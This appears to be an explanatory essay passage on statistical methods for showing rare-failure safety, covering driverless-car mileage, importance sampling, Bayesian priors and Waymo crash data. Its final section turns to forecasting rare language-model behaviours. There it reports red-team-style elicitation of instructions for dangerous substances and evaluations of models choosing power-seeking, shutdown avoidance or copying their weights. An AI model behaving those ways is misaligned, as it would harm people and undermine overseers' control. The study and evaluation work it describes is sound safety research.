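That is the easiest of the three questions. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all, and the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive that far. If the cars were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

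Less serious events are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a driverless car's injury rate is no higher. This is why comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers mostly use injuries and airbag deployments.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need methods besides test driving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that safety may be impossible to measure accurately until a great many of the cars are on the road.

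### What the calculation assumes

The 275 million miles count as evidence only if every mile carries the same small risk, independently of the others. The test must also cover the roads and weather the cars will encounter later, and somebody must notice every death. The calculation treats deaths as separate events, although one crash can kill several people. It also treats the human rate as fixed and known, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

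The argument also requires the car to stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Strigini, a software reliability researcher, who describes the argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strigini accepts the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident.

A software update breaks this assumption. Strictly, the mile count restarts at zero, because the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked. Suppose the fleet of 100 cars gets an update every month. Each version then drives about 1.8 million miles, and if nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 164 deaths per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

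Developers usually add up the miles of all their versions instead. This gives an average failure rate weighted by each version's mileage. If the newest version has driven 5% of the miles and is ten times as dangerous as the others, the average rises by only 45%. Pooling is reasonable if the updates are small and the developer tests each one thoroughly in other ways, but developers can't conclude from the mileage alone that the latest version is safe.

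### Staging dangerous situations

Most test miles provide almost no information because nothing dangerous happens in them. Testers can estimate the failure rate more efficiently by creating dangerous situations on purpose and then correcting for how often those situations occur in normal driving.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000. The carmaker stages 1,000 such cut-ins on a test track with a dummy vehicle, and its car crashes in 20 of them. The estimated rate of these crashes is

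(20 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 2 per million trips.

The 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per million trips. The carmaker would need about ten million ordinary trips to see 20 crashes.

The interval covers only chance variation on the track. If cut-ins are three times as common as the carmaker assumed, the estimate should be 6 per million, far outside the interval. Such an error is quite possible. If the carmaker based its figure on ten cut-ins in 100,000 recorded trips, the true frequency could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice that figure, even if the recordings were a perfect random sample. The car's own driving also affects how often cut-ins happen, since leaving a large gap in front encourages other drivers to move into it.

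The estimate also excludes crashes that don't involve cut-ins. If the car hits parked vehicles on ten trips in a million, its total crash rate is 12 per million, but staging more cut-ins would not reveal the additional crashes.

The staged cut-ins must also have the same mix of severity as real ones, or the tester has to weight them. Say half the staged cut-ins left a gap of less than ten metres, but only a tenth of the real ones do. Each close cut-in then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 19 of the 20 crashes followed close cut-ins, the corrected crash rate is

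(19 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.56%,

so the estimate falls from 2 to 0.56 per million trips. This is the same correction as for a test with too few night encounters, and it has the same weakness. One crash in the under-represented group accounts for about a third of the result.

The general method is importance sampling. If a situation x has probability P(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, the estimate is

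crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over the crashes of P(x)/q(x).

The estimate is unbiased as long as every situation that could lead to a crash on the road has some chance of being tested. A test of cut-ins alone doesn't meet this condition.

### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), by Feng, Sun and colleagues, was an early large demonstration of importance sampling in continuous traffic. They built simulated traffic that behaved like recorded human drivers, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. All the other cars kept driving normally.

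The program records how much each decision changed the odds. If a driver has a one in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment, and the network raises this to one in ten, that moment gets a factor of 0.001. The test's total weight is the product of the factors for all its moments.

Training such a network is hard because almost every moment of driving is harmless, so useful examples are scarce. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In the basic experiment, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

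In that experiment, the simulated car crashed about once in 310 tests, compared with once in 6.3 million in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the rates for different types of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in normal traffic would have required more than 20 million.

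"Unbiased" here means that the estimated crash rate agrees with the rate in simulated normal traffic. If real drivers behave differently from the simulated ones, the weights carry that error into the estimate. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left weather for later work. They also found that training the network differently made the test underestimate the crash rate. The formula's guarantee is therefore not enough, and the method is worth checking on a car with a known crash rate.

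Later work has turned the method into a proposed public test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part examination that an outside body could run without access to the car's software. One part resembles a driving test, with set tasks such as following another car and responding when one cuts in. The other uses importance sampling in simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate.

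Liu and colleagues include ordinary driving in the set tasks, citing a study in which more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who stages only emergencies could miss most crashes.

### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Test generators that search for failures don't produce each situation as often as it occurs on the road. If a search finds 50 crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, those situations could cause 50 crashes per million trips if each occurs once in a million trips, or 50 per billion if each occurs once in a billion.

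The tester can't correct this afterwards by weighting, because the search doesn't choose situations with known probabilities. Each choice depends on how the system responded to the previous ones, so nobody can calculate q(x). The same applies to a fixed list of scenarios that engineers wrote. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that crash rates from such lists are unreliable because the lists don't reflect how often each situation occurs in traffic.

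A search can still help design a test that does give a rate. If the search shows that the car has trouble with motorcycles at dusk, the tester can build a random generator that produces many of these situations with known probabilities. It is sensible to draw at least a tenth of the tests from ordinary traffic, so that no crash has a weight above ten and the test still covers kinds of crash that the search never found.

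### Adding what the assessor already believes

The rule of three uses only the test results. Engineers usually have other knowledge, for example from simulations, design reviews and earlier models of the car. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the data.

When there are few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the result. For example, the car needs 275 million miles without a death under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, but only about 176 million under the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on very low rates. Both are standard priors meant to express ignorance. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that assumptions of this kind risk "dangerously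 unsound reasoning".

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a driverless car is at least ten times as safe as a human driver. After n miles without a death, the assessor wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one. Write h for the human death rate per mile, ε for a tenth of it, and θ for the 80%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at exactly ε, the most dangerous rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above h, where the car is too dangerous but has the best chance of avoiding a death during the test.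 The confidence after the test is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − h)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% gives 159 million miles. Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times as safe | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows why the prior is disputed. An assessor who is confident enough at the start needs no test driving, so a developer has an incentive to argue for a high starting confidence. Defenders of the method can fairly reply that people who approve cars already rely on such beliefs, and that it is better to write them down where others can challenge them. But that doesn't establish where the 80% should come from. A death rate a tenth of the human one is about one death in 900 million miles, and simulations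 and design reviews can't easily support a figure that low. An assessor should therefore publish the whole table rather than one row.

The basic method also stops working after a single death. Some priors that fit the 80% belief put all of that 80% on a failure rate of zero, which one death rules out. The least favourable prior then leaves no confidence. To continue, the assessor has to add another belief, such as a lower limit on the failure rate of any real car.

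Several extensions deal with the assumptions behind the mileage. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for one failure making another more or less likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The earlier miles still count as evidence if the assessor is reasonably confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

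*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar methods for software updates, which require assuming that the update was an improvement. It also describes a staged approach, in which a developer releases the system on a small scale and gradually expands the release as safe operation justifies it. This limits the harm if the initial belief was wrong.

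### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
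| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Going by the published figures, Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because a count as small as three can vary a lot by chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of proof. The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo replies that recent versions account for a growing share, and that it tests each release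 separately before using it.

#### Unreported crashes

The US government estimates that human drivers don't report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo has to report nearly all of its crashes, so it corrects the human figure for unreported injuries. This correction raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77, and the reduction from 74% to 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may vary from city to city.

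It makes no such correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury. If people fail to report some of those crashes too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

#### Different roads

Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% below the local human rate but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses local crash data, leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

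The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is biased against Waymo if its taxis drive more at night than other cars do, and in its favor if they drive less. The cities also get hardly any snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results apply to those roads, and a tester who wanted a figure for rural Minnesota in January would need new data.

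#### Different definitions of a crash

Until 2025, federal rules required driverless-car companies to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Simply counting reports would therefore make Waymo's cars look far more dangerous than they are.

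Another mismatch arises because most crashes involve two vehicles, but official statistics often count each crash once. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That comes to 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts every crash that any of its vehicles is in, so the correct comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate a driver's crash rate relative to the average by a factor of 1.8.

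Waymo's figures include only crashes in which its vehicle hit something or was hit. If a Waymo taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash isn't in the comparison. Waymo says it excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that weren't part of the collision. The rule is consistent, but it could hide a harm if driverless cars cause this kind of crash more often than people do.

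#### An independent count

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and non-crashes from the federal reports. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met it, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

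The result depends partly on those judgements. If the researchers had accepted 50% more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 52%. The reduction also varied widely between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS largely agrees, and says the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and only Waymo does, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. A company with a poor record would have little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily, so Waymo's results can't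 be generalized to all driverless cars.

#### Who counts as a human driver

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars with few safety features. A careful driver in a new car may be much safer than average. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites its study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Compared with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

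Waymo's taxis are also sometimes empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did.

No single bias is large enough to explain the results. The estimated human rate would have to be 5.6 times too high to cancel the reduction in injury crashes. It is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. The comparison is much less certain for deaths, or against a sober driver in a new car.

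### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 prompts before releasing it to answer billions. If none of the test prompts produces dangerous instructions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow millions of failures.

An ordinary test takes one answer to each prompt and records a pass or a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 would almost always pass an ordinary test, but this method gives it a probability of 0.0001.

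The most dangerous prompts matter most, and a larger collection usually contains worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of prompts.

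Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. The developer can therefore expect failures that did not occur in the test.

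Many slightly dangerous prompts can also add up. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

For a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, this comes to 63%.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then measured the actual value. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before their final training.

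The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. In a safety test, a forecast that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

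In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model. That takes little computing but ignores all the other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

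They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere, this time varying the system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no system prompt in the test had yet made the model prefer the bad answer. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

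The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but their experiments can't show whether the line stays straight. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so a forecast from last month's prompts could be much too low.

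#### Searching for rare answers

Jones and colleagues warn against relying on prompts that a program has optimised to cause a failure. Such a program may find failures too rare to occur in use and may miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place.

Importance sampling could help here too, and they suggest using it to estimate elicitation probabilities with less computing. A tester could train a copy of the model to misbehave often, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This is easier for language models than for traffic, because a tester with access to both models can calculate the two probabilities exactly. But the weight of a long answer is the product of hundreds of ratios, one for each token, so small differences between the models compound and a few answers may end up with nearly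 all the weight.

It is also hard to build a copy that misbehaves in the same ways as the original. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods by how realistic their answers are, how well those answers cover the different forms of the behaviour, and how many model runs each method takes. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on those examples. For a behaviour that occurs once in ten million answers, the baseline would need about a billion answers to collect 100 examples.
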